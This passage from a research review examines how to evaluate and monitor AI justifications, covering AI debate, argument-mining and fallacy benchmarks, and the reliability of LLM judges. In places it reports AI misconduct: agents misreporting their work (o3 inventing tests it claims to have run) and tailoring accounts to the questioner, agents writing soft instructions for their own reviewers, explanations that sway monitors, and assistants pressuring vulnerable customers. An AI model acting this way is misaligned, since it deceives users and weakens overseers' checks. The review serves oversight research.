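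An agent that had lost track of its work should give everyone the same mistaken account, so confusion doesn't explain why an agent's account would depend on who is asking. In Redwood Research's experience, agents made excuses to AI reviewers but responded much more readily when a human user merely hinted that something was missing. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

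Wen and colleagues found that the same model misled more people after training on approval. Imitation can explain the wording of excuses, but not this change, so reward is the best-supported explanation for answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct. The evidence that reward causes biased reasoning is less consistent. Howe and Carroll saw biased reasoning increase when they rewarded a model for behaviour that conflicted with its later instructions. Anthropic found examples in its own training runs, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a single root cause.

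More than one of these explanations may apply at once. In o3's case, the missing record may have left a gap, human text may have suggested how to fill it, and the model may have learned in training that a complete answer scores better than "I don't know". An evaluator can test for confusion by giving the agent an accurate log of what it did and asking for a new report. If the agent still says it ran tests that aren't in the log, a missing record isn't the reason.

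### Debate before a judge

Raters would approve fewer wrong answers if someone pointed out the faults. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, each trying to win. They hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because a lie should be harder to defend than to refute.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps judges find the right answer in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. They could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76 and 48 per cent. Judges became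 more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive.

Khan and colleagues measured whether the judge reached the right answer, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether the persuader's claims were accurate, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Khan's debaters also faced an opponent with the same text, and the judge could see which quotations were real. British voters talking to a persuasive chatbot had neither an opposing debater nor verified quotations to help them.

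In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But they clearly did better with debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results of that second comparison were mixed.

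The political persuasion experiments were consultancies in this sense, as is most advice from a chatbot that has taken a side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) compared consultancy with debate among people who already held views about COVID-19 or climate change. They judged claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers disagree than after hearing one. Those who started with mainstream views benefited more than the sceptics, so debate didn't remove the influence of earlier beliefs.

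A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in a long argument. It might divide its case into hundreds of steps, so that the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The result is mathematical, and its assumptions may not hold for ordinary arguments.

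### When arguing to win helps find the truth

The case for adversarial argument is that someone who wants to win will look harder for faults in the other side's reasoning than a neutral reader would. A debater doesn't have to be fair for this to work. If the assistant tells Dana to stop taking cash, an opponent will mention her older customers because that helps its own side.

Both sides of a debate need a real chance to answer. AI's lead over elite debaters came from writing more and faster, so a slower opponent would leave many of its claims unanswered. Even equal time may not be enough. If a false claim takes 10 seconds to make and 60 to refute, then in five minutes one side can make 30 claims and the other can refute only 5. A judge who counts unanswered points would pick the wrong side. It is better for the judge to let the opponent choose one important claim, examine it thoroughly,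 and trust the speaker less if it is false.

The opponents also have to really disagree. Ko and Geiping describe a debate between two copies of Nemotron in which the models sounded intense but hardly rebutted each other. A judge would have learned little more from them than from one model. The judge needs a way to check the evidence too, as quotations allowed Khan's judges to do. Otherwise the debate may only show which side is the better speaker, as the readers' votes in the PERSUASIO debates did.

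Finally, an AI system shouldn't set up its own reviewer. Redwood Research found that when agents did this, they sometimes gave the reviewers instructions that led to much softer reviews. Reviewers also missed more cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. Ruth could ask a second assistant to make the strongest case for Bid A, and ask both assistants to quote the bid documents, which she can check. She should write the second assistant's instructions herself and leave out the first one's recommendation, so the second can't defer to it.

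## Where argument mining fails

Ruth can read two assistants' cases about a roof herself, but a developer with millions of conversations needs software to do it. The field of argument mining builds programs that find the claims and premises in a text, identify how they relate and label any fallacies. Researchers have developed most of these programs on essays, debates and forum posts. The programs make many mistakes even on these texts, and AI justifications add further difficulties.

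### One reply through the pipeline

Suppose Ruth tells the first assistant that Bid B's guarantee doesn't cover flat roofs, and it replies, "Experienced roofers will tell you that guarantees rarely pay out. Bid B's firm has been trading for 40 years. And do you really want to explain a leak to the parents in January?" The usual pipeline takes such a text through six steps. The results in this table are invented but plausible:

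| Step | Result | What the result misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into units | Two statements, leaving out the question | The question puts the most pressure on Ruth |
| Label claims and premises | Claim: guarantees rarely pay out. Premise: the firm is 40 years old | The assistant is really defending Bid B, which it recommended in an earlier message |
| Link the units | The firm's age supports the claim about guarantees | The firm's age supports Bid B, and only if old firms repair leaks they have no duty to repair |
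| Identify the type of argument | Appeal to expert opinion | Whether any roofer has said this |
| Label fallacies | Appeal to authority | The assistant has dropped the guarantee, its own main reason, without saying so |
| Score the quality | Fairly high, because the reply is clear, specific and polite | Ruth's objection still has no answer |

A good program might avoid some of these mistakes, for instance by classifying the question about the parents as a warning. But it can't find the worst fault, the silent withdrawal of the guarantee, without the earlier message that relied on the guarantee.

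Errors also build up along the pipeline. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all six steps are right only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). A large language model can skip the pipeline and judge the whole text at once, but it still has to identify the claims and their support.

Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, measured how well eleven language models do these jobs, using 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. They scored most tasks with *F*₁, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's finds that are right) with recall *R* (the share of the right answers that the model finds):

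*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

GPT-4.1 did best overall. With four worked examples in its prompt, it averaged 0.60 out of 1 on finding arguments and their relations, 0.56 on reasoning tasks such as naming fallacies, and 0.48 on judging quality. Every model did badly at splitting a text into units, and even one trained on that task scored only 0.27. This figure understates the models' ability, because a unit counts as wrong if its boundary is off by one word. The low scores for judging quality are more worrying, because larger models were only slightly better at it than small ones.

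### Learning the dataset instead of the task

A model that scores well on one dataset may not score well on another. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained four small language models on the simple task of telling sentences that contain an argument from sentences that don't. They used 17 datasets, which included persuasive essays, medical abstracts, presidential debates and tweets. When the models were trained and tested on the same dataset, the best scores averaged 0.79. When they were tested on a different one, 97 per cent of the scores were below 0.79, 62 per cent were below 0.65, and 8 per cent were below 0.5, which is roughly what random guessing would achieve.

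To find out what the models had learned, the researchers deleted punctuation and function words, about half the words in each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". Words such as "because" and "therefore" do much to mark a sentence as an argument, so a model that relied on them should have scored much worse without them. On unfamiliar datasets, three of the four models' scores fell by at most 0.02, but those scores were already low and had little room to fall. On familiar datasets, the best model for each still scored within 0.07 of the original record on average. The models had apparently learned which topics and words were common among a dataset's arguments.

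A model can score well on a dataset by learning its quirks instead of learning to recognize arguments. In one of the datasets, the labels depend on five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". A model scored 0.96 on it, the highest score in the study, but models trained on it scored no more than 0.63 on any other dataset.

Two changes to training partly helped. The fourth model, WRAP, which had extra training on the structure of arguments, handled new datasets best. Its score also fell the most when the function words were removed, which suggests that it had been using them. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the seventeenth raised the average scores to between 0.63 and 0.66. That is still too low for a program that has to judge advice about school roofs, a subject none of the datasets covers.

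### Fallacies and their sound counterparts

Whether a personal attack is a fallacy depends on whether the argument relies on trust in the person attacked. If a surveyor recommends Bid B, it is fair to point out that the surveyor's brother owns the firm that submitted it. If the surveyor only reported the size of the roof, which anyone can measure, the same remark is a fallacy. Software given only the remark has to label it the same way in both cases. In ArgBench, one model detected personal attacks with a score of 0.91, but it could have done so without judging whether the attacks were fair.

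In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) tested whether programs make this kind of judgement for eight other fallacies. Citing a named climatologist about the climate is a sound appeal to expert opinion, but citing a talk-show host is a fallacious one, so a test should include plenty of both. Two annotators examined 183 items that four benchmarks class as free of fallacies, and found that only three were sound arguments of a type the benchmarks also list as a fallacy. A program that flags every appeal to an expert as fallacious would look accurate on such a test.

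For each fallacious comment, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sound argument of the same type and, as a control, an argument of a different type on the same topic. A classifier trained on a benchmark called CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6 per cent of the benchmark's own non-fallacious comments, but 58.9 per cent of the new sound arguments. It labelled 85.9 per cent of the controls as the fallacy that matched their own type of argument, and 0.4 per cent as the original comment's fallacy. The classifier recognised types of argument well but was poor at telling whether someone had misused them.

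The new arguments might have contained subtle fallacies, so three people checked a sample of 72 and accepted 67 as sound. The classifier also flagged 7 of 13 sound arguments of the relevant types that people had written for other purposes. That sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the one for the new arguments.

At these rates, a developer would see more false alarms than real fallacies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments contain a fallacy and a program catches 80 of them. If it wrongly flags 16.6 per cent of the other 900, it raises 149 false alarms, and about 35 per cent of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 58.9 per cent, it raises 530 false alarms, and only 13 per cent of its flags are right. The second case is too pessimistic because it assumes that every sound argument resembles a fallacy. However, assistants often cite experts, common practice and likely consequences,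 each of which has a fallacious counterpart.

### Meaning that isn't in the words

In a 1984 debate with Walter Mondale, who was 56, the 73-year-old Ronald Reagan promised not to exploit "my opponent's youth and inexperience" for political purposes. This was a joke that deflected worries about Reagan's own age, though taken literally it was a promise of restraint. A collection of fallacies from presidential debates labels it as a personal attack, but that label is debatable.

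Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, asked several models to reply to Reagan's joke about Mondale's youth and inexperience. One answer from Gemini 2.5 defended youth as "fresh energy" and inexperience as freedom from past mistakes. Mondale, who had understood the joke, replied that he had not made the president's age an issue. A program needs to recognize what Reagan was doing before it can judge whether a reply answers him.

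Missing premises cause similar trouble. The roofing assistant mentions the firm's 40 years in business and leaves Ruth to infer that the firm would repair a leak without a guarantee. She might reject that assumption if the assistant stated it. Feger and colleagues assumed that arguments without clear verbal signals were rare in their datasets and did not examine them separately. Such arguments may well be more common in eristic persuasion than in ordinary argument, because a speaker who leaves a weak premise unstated gives the listener less to attack.

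A program that keeps a commitment store automatically must recognise indirect moves as well as direct ones. PERSUASIO's software often mislabelled the indirect ones. For example, "I suppose the guarantee isn't everything" could be a concession, a retraction or a way of changing the subject, and each would leave a different entry in the store.

### Hedging and deflection in court

Witnesses under cross-examination have good reason to hedge and deflect, so trials are a useful place to test whether software can interpret these moves. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) scores each answer by how much it helps or hurts the witness. A helpful commitment scores 1, a neutral one 0.5, an answer with no relevant commitment −0.5, and a damaging commitment −1.

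Zheng and colleagues then adjust the score if the answer is irrelevant, unclear or apparently insincere. These faults make a helpful answer less valuable, because the jury has less reason to trust it, and a damaging answer less harmful, because the admission is less explicit. A witness who contradicts an earlier answer loses all the benefit gained up to that point. They acknowledge that the exact values are somewhat arbitrary, but the scores predicted 74.6 per cent of annotators' judgements about which side was winning.

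Three annotators labelled about 800 turns from the O.J. Simpson, Enron and West Memphis Three trials. Twelve models then did the same task. The table compares how well people agreed with each other with the models' average agreement with people. In both columns, 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judgement | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
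| Is the answer relevant? | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Is it clear? | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Does it seem sincere? | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Does it help or harm the speaker? | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit score | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty score | 0.66 | 0.13 |

The models could often tell whether an answer was relevant, but seldom what it did for the witness. Their scores on the first three questions also overstate their ability, because most answers had none of the faults, so a model could score well by rarely reporting one.

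Language models misjudge whether evasive answers help or harm a witness, and they err in both directions. In one case, a lawyer asked an expert witness how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that one court had rejected a line of testimony related to his, which was a damaging admission in careful wording. One model identified the damage, then the careful wording, reversed its assessment several times and concluded that the answer helped him. In another case, a lawyer asked a flight attendant whether she had falsified an incident report, and she replied that, to her knowledge, a colleague had once "corrected" one. This helped her because it suggested her innocence without her having to state it. GPT-4o identified the evasion and concluded that she had harmed her case.

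Models with explicit reasoning usually did no better than their ordinary versions and were worse at scoring penalties. Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The mistakes matter for AI justifications because agents use the same kind of wording. For example, a program could misread an agent's admission of a "known limitation" in a report to Leila as a point in the agent's favour.

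The score doesn't measure good faith, since an honest witness who admits a mistake loses points. An evaluator would have to treat lost points as a sign of good faith. If an assistant has faced several sound objections and never made a commitment that lowered its score, it has probably been arguing to win.

### Why politeness proves little

Personal attacks are among the easiest signs of a quarrel to detect. Gajewska and colleagues studied 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character and the other replied. They classified a reply as a rebuttal if the candidate disputed the accusation, an undercutter if the candidate argued that the accusation didn't support the attacker's conclusion, and a counterattack if the candidate attacked the attacker's character. When Donald Trump said that Hillary Clinton lacked the stamina to be president, she offered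 a rebuttal by pointing to her travels as secretary of state. Calling him a corrupt liar would have been a counterattack.

Five models then replied to the same attacks, first as generic debaters and then in the role of the candidate:

| Speaker | Rebuttal (%) | Undercutter (%) | Counterattack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59 | 9 | 32 |
| Models as generic debaters, average | 67 | 18 | 15 |
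| Models as candidates, average | 76 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as candidate | 91 | 7 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 as candidate | 71 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro as candidate | 64 | 10 | 26 |

Most of the models attacked back much less often than people did. The human figure of 32 per cent comes from only 97 exchanges and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so Grok and Gemini 3.0 Pro may not differ from people.

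The labels are also less independent than they seem. One human expert, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 classified the replies and settled most disagreements by majority vote. The expert's agreement with the two models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62 and 0.63. This is respectable, but there was no second human rater for comparison, and both models judged some of their own replies.

Gajewska and colleagues regard the shortage of counterattacks as a lack of debating skill and blame safety training, although they didn't compare models with and without that training. The same restraint is welcome in an assistant that gives advice, but it shouldn't be mistaken for good faith. In this scheme, a reply counts as a rebuttal if it disputes the accusation, whether or not it is true. The early version of o3's explanation that it had lost its prime number when it closed a program contained no insults, only factual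 claims, all of them invented. The reply to Ruth about experienced roofers contains no insults either.

Some counterattacks are fair, such as listing promises the opponent has broken. A program that counted attacks would give a lower score to a candidate who made a fair one, but it would pass o3.

### Forecasting hostility

*Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) reviews tools that predict when an online discussion is about to turn hostile. These tools read a conversation up to a certain point and estimate whether something such as a personal attack will follow, so that a moderator can step in beforehand. Useful signals include a loss of politeness, a burst of second-person pronouns and a sudden drop in how well replies fit the topic. The tools vary in how well they perform, and even experienced moderators aren't confident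 that they can spot the signs. Intervening unnecessarily can itself make a discussion more toxic.

These tools suit forums, where moderators want to prevent hostility. In a conversation with an assistant, they could easily flag the wrong party. Suppose Ruth writes, "You still haven't told me what happens if the roof leaks. Do you know or don't you?" She is impatient and has said "you" three times, while the assistant has been courteous. A forecast based on these signals would flag her message, although she is the one asking for a reason.

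Many eristic conversations with an assistant would give the program nothing to forecast, because when the pressure works, the user accepts the advice and thanks the assistant for it. Of the signals Korre and colleagues list, the drop in relevance is the most promising here. For example, a reply about 40 years in business is irrelevant to a question about flat roofs, however politely the assistant words it.

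### When annotators disagree

Programs learn to detect fallacies from human labels, and people often disagree about those labels. For *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. They worked in five rounds, discussed their differences after each one, and spent about 380 person-hours in total. Their agreement was still only 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 on how to label them.

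Agreement varied a lot between fallacies:

| Fallacy | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Casting doubt on someone's credibility | 0.71 |
| Slogan | 0.71 |
| Personal attack | 0.67 |
| Misrepresenting an opponent (straw man) | 0.56 |
| Changing the subject (red herring) | 0.44 |
| Evading the burden of proof | 0.43 |
| Vagueness | 0.37 |
| Choosing only favourable evidence (cherry picking) | 0.34 |

Polite assistants are unlikely to commit the fallacies at the top of the table. The ones at the bottom are closer to what the lender's assistant did to Maria. Experts understandably disagree about cherry picking, because they can see the evidence a post includes but often don't know what it leaves out. A program trained on their labels has the same problem.

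Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because a short post can have two reasonable readings. Ramponi and colleagues therefore kept both experts' labels and treated each set as equally valid. Other researchers remove the disputed cases. *SLURG* (2025) had four annotators label 150 samples and tested language models only on those where agreement exceeded 0.80. This makes the answers more reliable, but it excludes the cases that people find hard. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge subtle AI justifications, where people would probably disagree.

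People's labels can also depend on things other than the argument, as with the disguised threats that students rated as fairly reasonable. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that people became worse at detecting fallacies when language models rewrote fallacious arguments in more emotional terms. If annotators miss a fallacy because of its wording, a program trained on their labels will learn to miss it too.

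### Forum posts and fluent AI prose

Nearly all the text behind these programs comes from people. Of the 17 datasets that Feger and colleagues used, six come from online debates, four from academic writing, two from spoken debates, one from Twitter and one from an encyclopedia. The other three are mixed. The fallacy benchmark CoCoLoFa is a partial exception, because a language model helped its writers.

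AI assistants make few spelling mistakes, rarely swear and often mention an objection before setting it aside. A forum user who writes this way may be more thoughtful than average, so a program trained on forum posts could learn to treat it as a sign of quality. In an assistant's reply, it may only be a habit of style.

So far there is little direct evidence about how much the difference matters. Singh and colleagues provide some, using a collection of sound arguments that resemble fallacies from a 2026 competition called Touché. Each argument appears both as a raw Reddit comment and as a version rewritten to make sense on its own. The classifier's false alarm rate was 24.6 per cent on the raw comments and 26.2 per cent on the rewritten ones, so tidier prose had little effect. But the rewritten comments were still short and informal, and the test measured only false alarms, so it doesn't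 show whether a program would miss a fallacy in a smooth 300-word answer.

Datasets of whole conversations have the same gap. *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) uses more than 9,000 discussions from 2015 to 2018 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers count it as an advantage that no language model wrote any of the discussions, and for their purpose it was. But someone who wants to recognise when an AI assistant shifts from informing to persuading would be working from examples written by people.

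Jung and colleagues also point out that the quality of a conversation depends on how the replies combine, not only on each reply. For example, a concession has a different effect before a challenge than after one. They found no existing data that labelled conversations by how similar their dynamics were, so they created their own. Most of the other datasets label sentences or single posts, which are too short to reveal a gradual shift.

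### Do current language models read context better?

Many of these failures come from small models that processed one sentence at a time. A large language model can process the whole conversation, has some background knowledge of roofs and guarantees, and can explain its verdict. It does better in several studies, as we could reasonably expect.

Singh and colleagues repeated their test with three such models, none of which had trained on the benchmark:

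| Model | Wrongly flagged, benchmark's own non-fallacious comments (%) | Wrongly flagged, sound arguments of the same type as a fallacy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the benchmark | 16.6 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 |

The gap between the columns is much smaller for the language models. When the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it was, all three models flagged the sound counterparts less often than the benchmark's own comments. Asking for a label seems to encourage a model to find something that fits it. All three still confused the type of argument with its misuse to some extent. With the original question, Sonnet 5 gave sound arguments the name of the corresponding fallacy 31 percentage points more often than it gave that name to controls.

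Models are also getting better at implied meaning. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models still tend to fall back on literal readings. The researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. For example, someone who asks whether the guarantee covers flat roofs and hears that the firm has an excellent reputation can reason that the assistant would probably have said yes if it did. The trained model came within one percentage point of estimated human performance on three tests. Since a small model improved this much without human labels, literal readings are unlikely to be a permanent limitation.

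Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that information about an argument's source biases people's judgements of fallacies more than it biases those of language models. So when a model disagrees with human labels, the labels may be wrong.

The evidence against the optimistic view comes mainly from longer and less cooperative exchanges. Korre and colleagues conclude that language models can match people at annotating the structure of arguments, but do worse at assessing a whole discussion or understanding its social side. The courtroom results fit this pattern, because understanding a witness's answer requires knowing what each side is trying to achieve. More reasoning didn't reliably help in the courtroom tests or in ArgBench, where GPT-4.1's score on the fallacy and reasoning tasks fell from 0.56 with worked examples to 0.47 when it had to think step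 by step.

How researchers pose the question can matter more than which model they use. Jung and colleagues tested whether a program could tell which of two conversations had developed more like a third. When they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the transcripts and asked how similar they were, it picked the right one 58 per cent of the time for conversations on the same topic, where guessing would score 50. When they had the same model list the main moves in one conversation and check whether they appeared in the same order in the other, it was right 92 per cent of the time. A language model had written most of the test conversations, so real ones may be harder to compare.

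The same may be true of Ruth's conversation. To answer "Is this reply fallacious?", a model must choose a standard, find the relevant context and decide what counts as a breach, all at once. A model can more easily determine whether the assistant ever explained who would pay for a leak in a flat roof, and a person can more easily check that answer.

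## Designing an evaluation or a monitor

Narrow questions, such as whether an assistant ever told Ruth who would pay for a leak, can form the basis of an evaluation, in which testers talk to a system before people rely on it, or a monitor, which checks real conversations. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately, but the combination described here is a proposal, and a few of its steps are untested.

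### An evaluation in seven steps

Suppose a consumer organisation wants to test the lender's assistant that steered Maria towards a fixed-rate mortgage. A proposed first step is for the testers to write down the expected dialogue type before seeing any replies. A customer who asks how two mortgages differ wants information, so she should hear the drawbacks of both. The testers also include a customer who asks for the best case for a fixed rate, because a sound evaluation shouldn't penalise a one-sided answer to that request.

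Next, evaluators collect justifications, asking each question several times because the answers vary. Simulated customers make this affordable. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models with the same simulated user, producing 13,000 conversations. But models may behave differently with simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones. The persuasive effects they measured also differed between finance, health and public policy, so a good result on mortgages is weak evidence about medical advice.

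In the third step, the testers issue prepared challenges, some sound and some unsound. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) challenged 14 models in 2,310 scenarios, with mild, medium and strong versions of objections such as "That's baseless" and "You're not qualified to advise on this". The objections came from templates and were used regardless of whether the model was right. Since about 96 per cent of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, the factual part of the study mostly shows how models respond to unsound objections.

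Kim and Khashabi used good and bad objections, but they had an answer key. For advice, testers can build a partial key from facts they control. Suppose the lender's product sheet lists a charge for selling the flat within five years. A sound objection is, "I'll probably sell within two years, and your sheet lists a charge for leaving early." An unsound one is, "I'll probably redecorate within two years, and your sheet lists a charge for leaving early." The two are almost identical in length and tone, but only the first is a reason against the fixed rate. Using matched objections to test advice is also a proposal.

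The fourth step is to log what the assistant asserts, concedes and withdraws, leaving out apologies. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, models validated the user in 85 per cent of replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, yet kept their original claim in 65 per cent. Even in replies with an explicit apology, they kept the claim 59 per cent of the time. People also found it hard to agree on whether a model had kept, softened, abandoned or replaced a claim (a kappa of 0.54). Agreement rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged these categories into two, keeping and dropping. Testers can make this judgement easier by choosing in advance the sentence that a sound objection should remove, such as "the fixed rate suits you best".

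Fifth, they score rule breaches with yes-or-no questions. Did the assistant attribute to the customer something she hadn't said? Did it leave a question unanswered and then rely on the disputed claim again? A person or program that answers "yes" has to quote the passage.

Sixth, they repeat the conversations with changed inputs. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method for this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They recorded which of two options a model recommended when the company had given it no goal, then instructed it to promote the other. In one scenario, an airline customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it said the customer should take it "considering how tight things are right now."

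The researchers also wrote a second version of each message, in which the customer said, for instance, that money was no issue. They could then calculate how much the goal made the assistant target vulnerable people:

targeting = (*Gᵥ* − *Nᵥ*) − (*G꜀* − *N꜀*)

Here *G* is the percentage of replies that use the customer's situation as pressure when the assistant has a goal, and *N* is the percentage when it has none. The subscript *v* marks vulnerable customers and *c* marks the comparison group. If the goal raises the figure from 2 to 15 per cent for people short of money and from 1 to 4 per cent for everyone else, the targeting effect is 13 − 3 = 10 points. Across nine open-weight models, Jiang and colleagues found an effect of 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. The models pressed customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said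 they knew a lot. Results also varied by model, with Gemini models pushing an openly stated goal in 86 to 91 per cent of replies and GPT-6.1 Sol in at most about 2 per cent.

Finally, the testers report each score separately. Suppose one assistant never breaks a rule but ignores every sound objection, and another is mediocre at both. Both could get a combined "good faith" score of 50, although they need different fixes. These qualities also seem to vary separately. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, how much a model validated users was nearly unrelated to how firmly it kept its claims.

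| Score | Has anyone tried it? | What a poor result would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the stated purpose | No, this is a proposal | Rewriting the operator's instructions, or telling users that the assistant is selling |
| Sound and unsound objections accepted | Yes, for questions with an answer key | Training on both kinds of objection, and warning users not to treat the assistant's defence as confirmation |
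| Claims and reasons silently dropped | Partly, in formal debates | Making the assistant state its corrections explicitly |
| Rule breaches per 100 replies | Yes, with other sets of rules | Reading the quoted passages and fixing the commonest fault |
| Effect of changed inputs | Yes | Removing the influence, or disclosing it if it is legitimate |

### How far to trust an LLM judge

LLM judges will have to do most of the scoring, because people can't read thousands of conversations. The judges do better with specific questions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an LLM judge decided whether a reply broke one rule. The judge agreed with people in 86.7 per cent of cases, and people agreed with each other in 88.9 per cent. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored whole conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5, and gave the same score to only 6 of 17. Yes-or-no questions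 look like the safer choice, although the tasks also differed, so the form of the question isn't the only cause of the gap.

Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to find manipulative tactics matched expert labels on 94.8 per cent of clear examples, but matched ordinary people's labels on 57.3 per cent of borderline ones. The second figure is probably a better guide to how the judge would perform on polite assistants, which rarely produce clear examples.

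Percentage agreement can mislead when nearly all the cases are alike. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a person and a judge agreed on one feature in 17 of 19 conversations, but the kappa was 0 because the person had marked the feature as present in all 19. Likewise, if 1 in 200 justifications is eristic, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Combining the labels of people who disagree can also mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans. Testers should therefore compare the judge with each rater individually, and the raters with each other.

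Some influences on a judge have nothing to do with the argument. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred the same kind of answer when a label attributed it to an expert rather than an ordinary person, a language model or an unknown source. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to those dated 1950. Testers can remove such labels. To check for a preference for length, they can pad an answer with redundant sentences, as in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025). If the padding changes the verdict, the judge is rewarding length.

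The justification itself can also sway the judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. These are the averages:

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4 | 23.3 |
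| A plain explanation | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| The reasoning produced with the answer | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

An ordinary explanation misled the judges as much as an argument designed to persuade. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

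Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (*d′*) from its general reluctance to accept an answer (*c*). If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected, *R* is the share of right answers rejected, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

*d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

*c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

Based on the averages in the table, a plain explanation raises *d′* only from about 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges were about as good at telling answers apart as before, but much more willing to accept any of them.

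These were questions about images, but written reasoning also misled Howe and Carroll's small monitor, though it misled a larger one in at most 2 of about 60 cases. It doesn't work well here to save compute by sending a large model only the cases that a small one rates as doubtful, because a small model misled by the reasoning won't rate the case as doubtful.

A judge has to read a justification to evaluate it, but testers can leave it out when they ask about the recommendation itself. In one conversation, they can ask whether the recommendation fits the product sheet, with the justification removed. In another, they can ask whether the justification breaks a particular rule. They can then repeat the first question with the justification included, and count the changed verdicts separately for good and bad recommendations. If the judge now approves more of the bad ones, its other verdicts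 need checking too. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to be conservative, or having them answer the question themselves first, helped on average. The benefit varied, and one model did slightly worse with the conservative instruction.

LLM judges are a poor guide to what persuades people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models replies from the forum ChangeMyView, where the original posters had recorded which replies changed their minds. The models' agreement with the posters was barely better than chance (kappas from 0.079 to 0.178). Longer replies and links to sources impressed both people and models. But people responded more to new ideas and assertive wording, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A judge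 may therefore underestimate how strongly an emotional appeal, such as a remark about explaining a decision to one's family, affects the reader.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so five LLM judges can all make the same mistake. A judge's explanation for its verdict isn't reliable either. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested judges on summaries and found that they often made up reasons to fit labels the researchers had manipulated. A quotation from the conversation is more useful because a reviewer can look it up.

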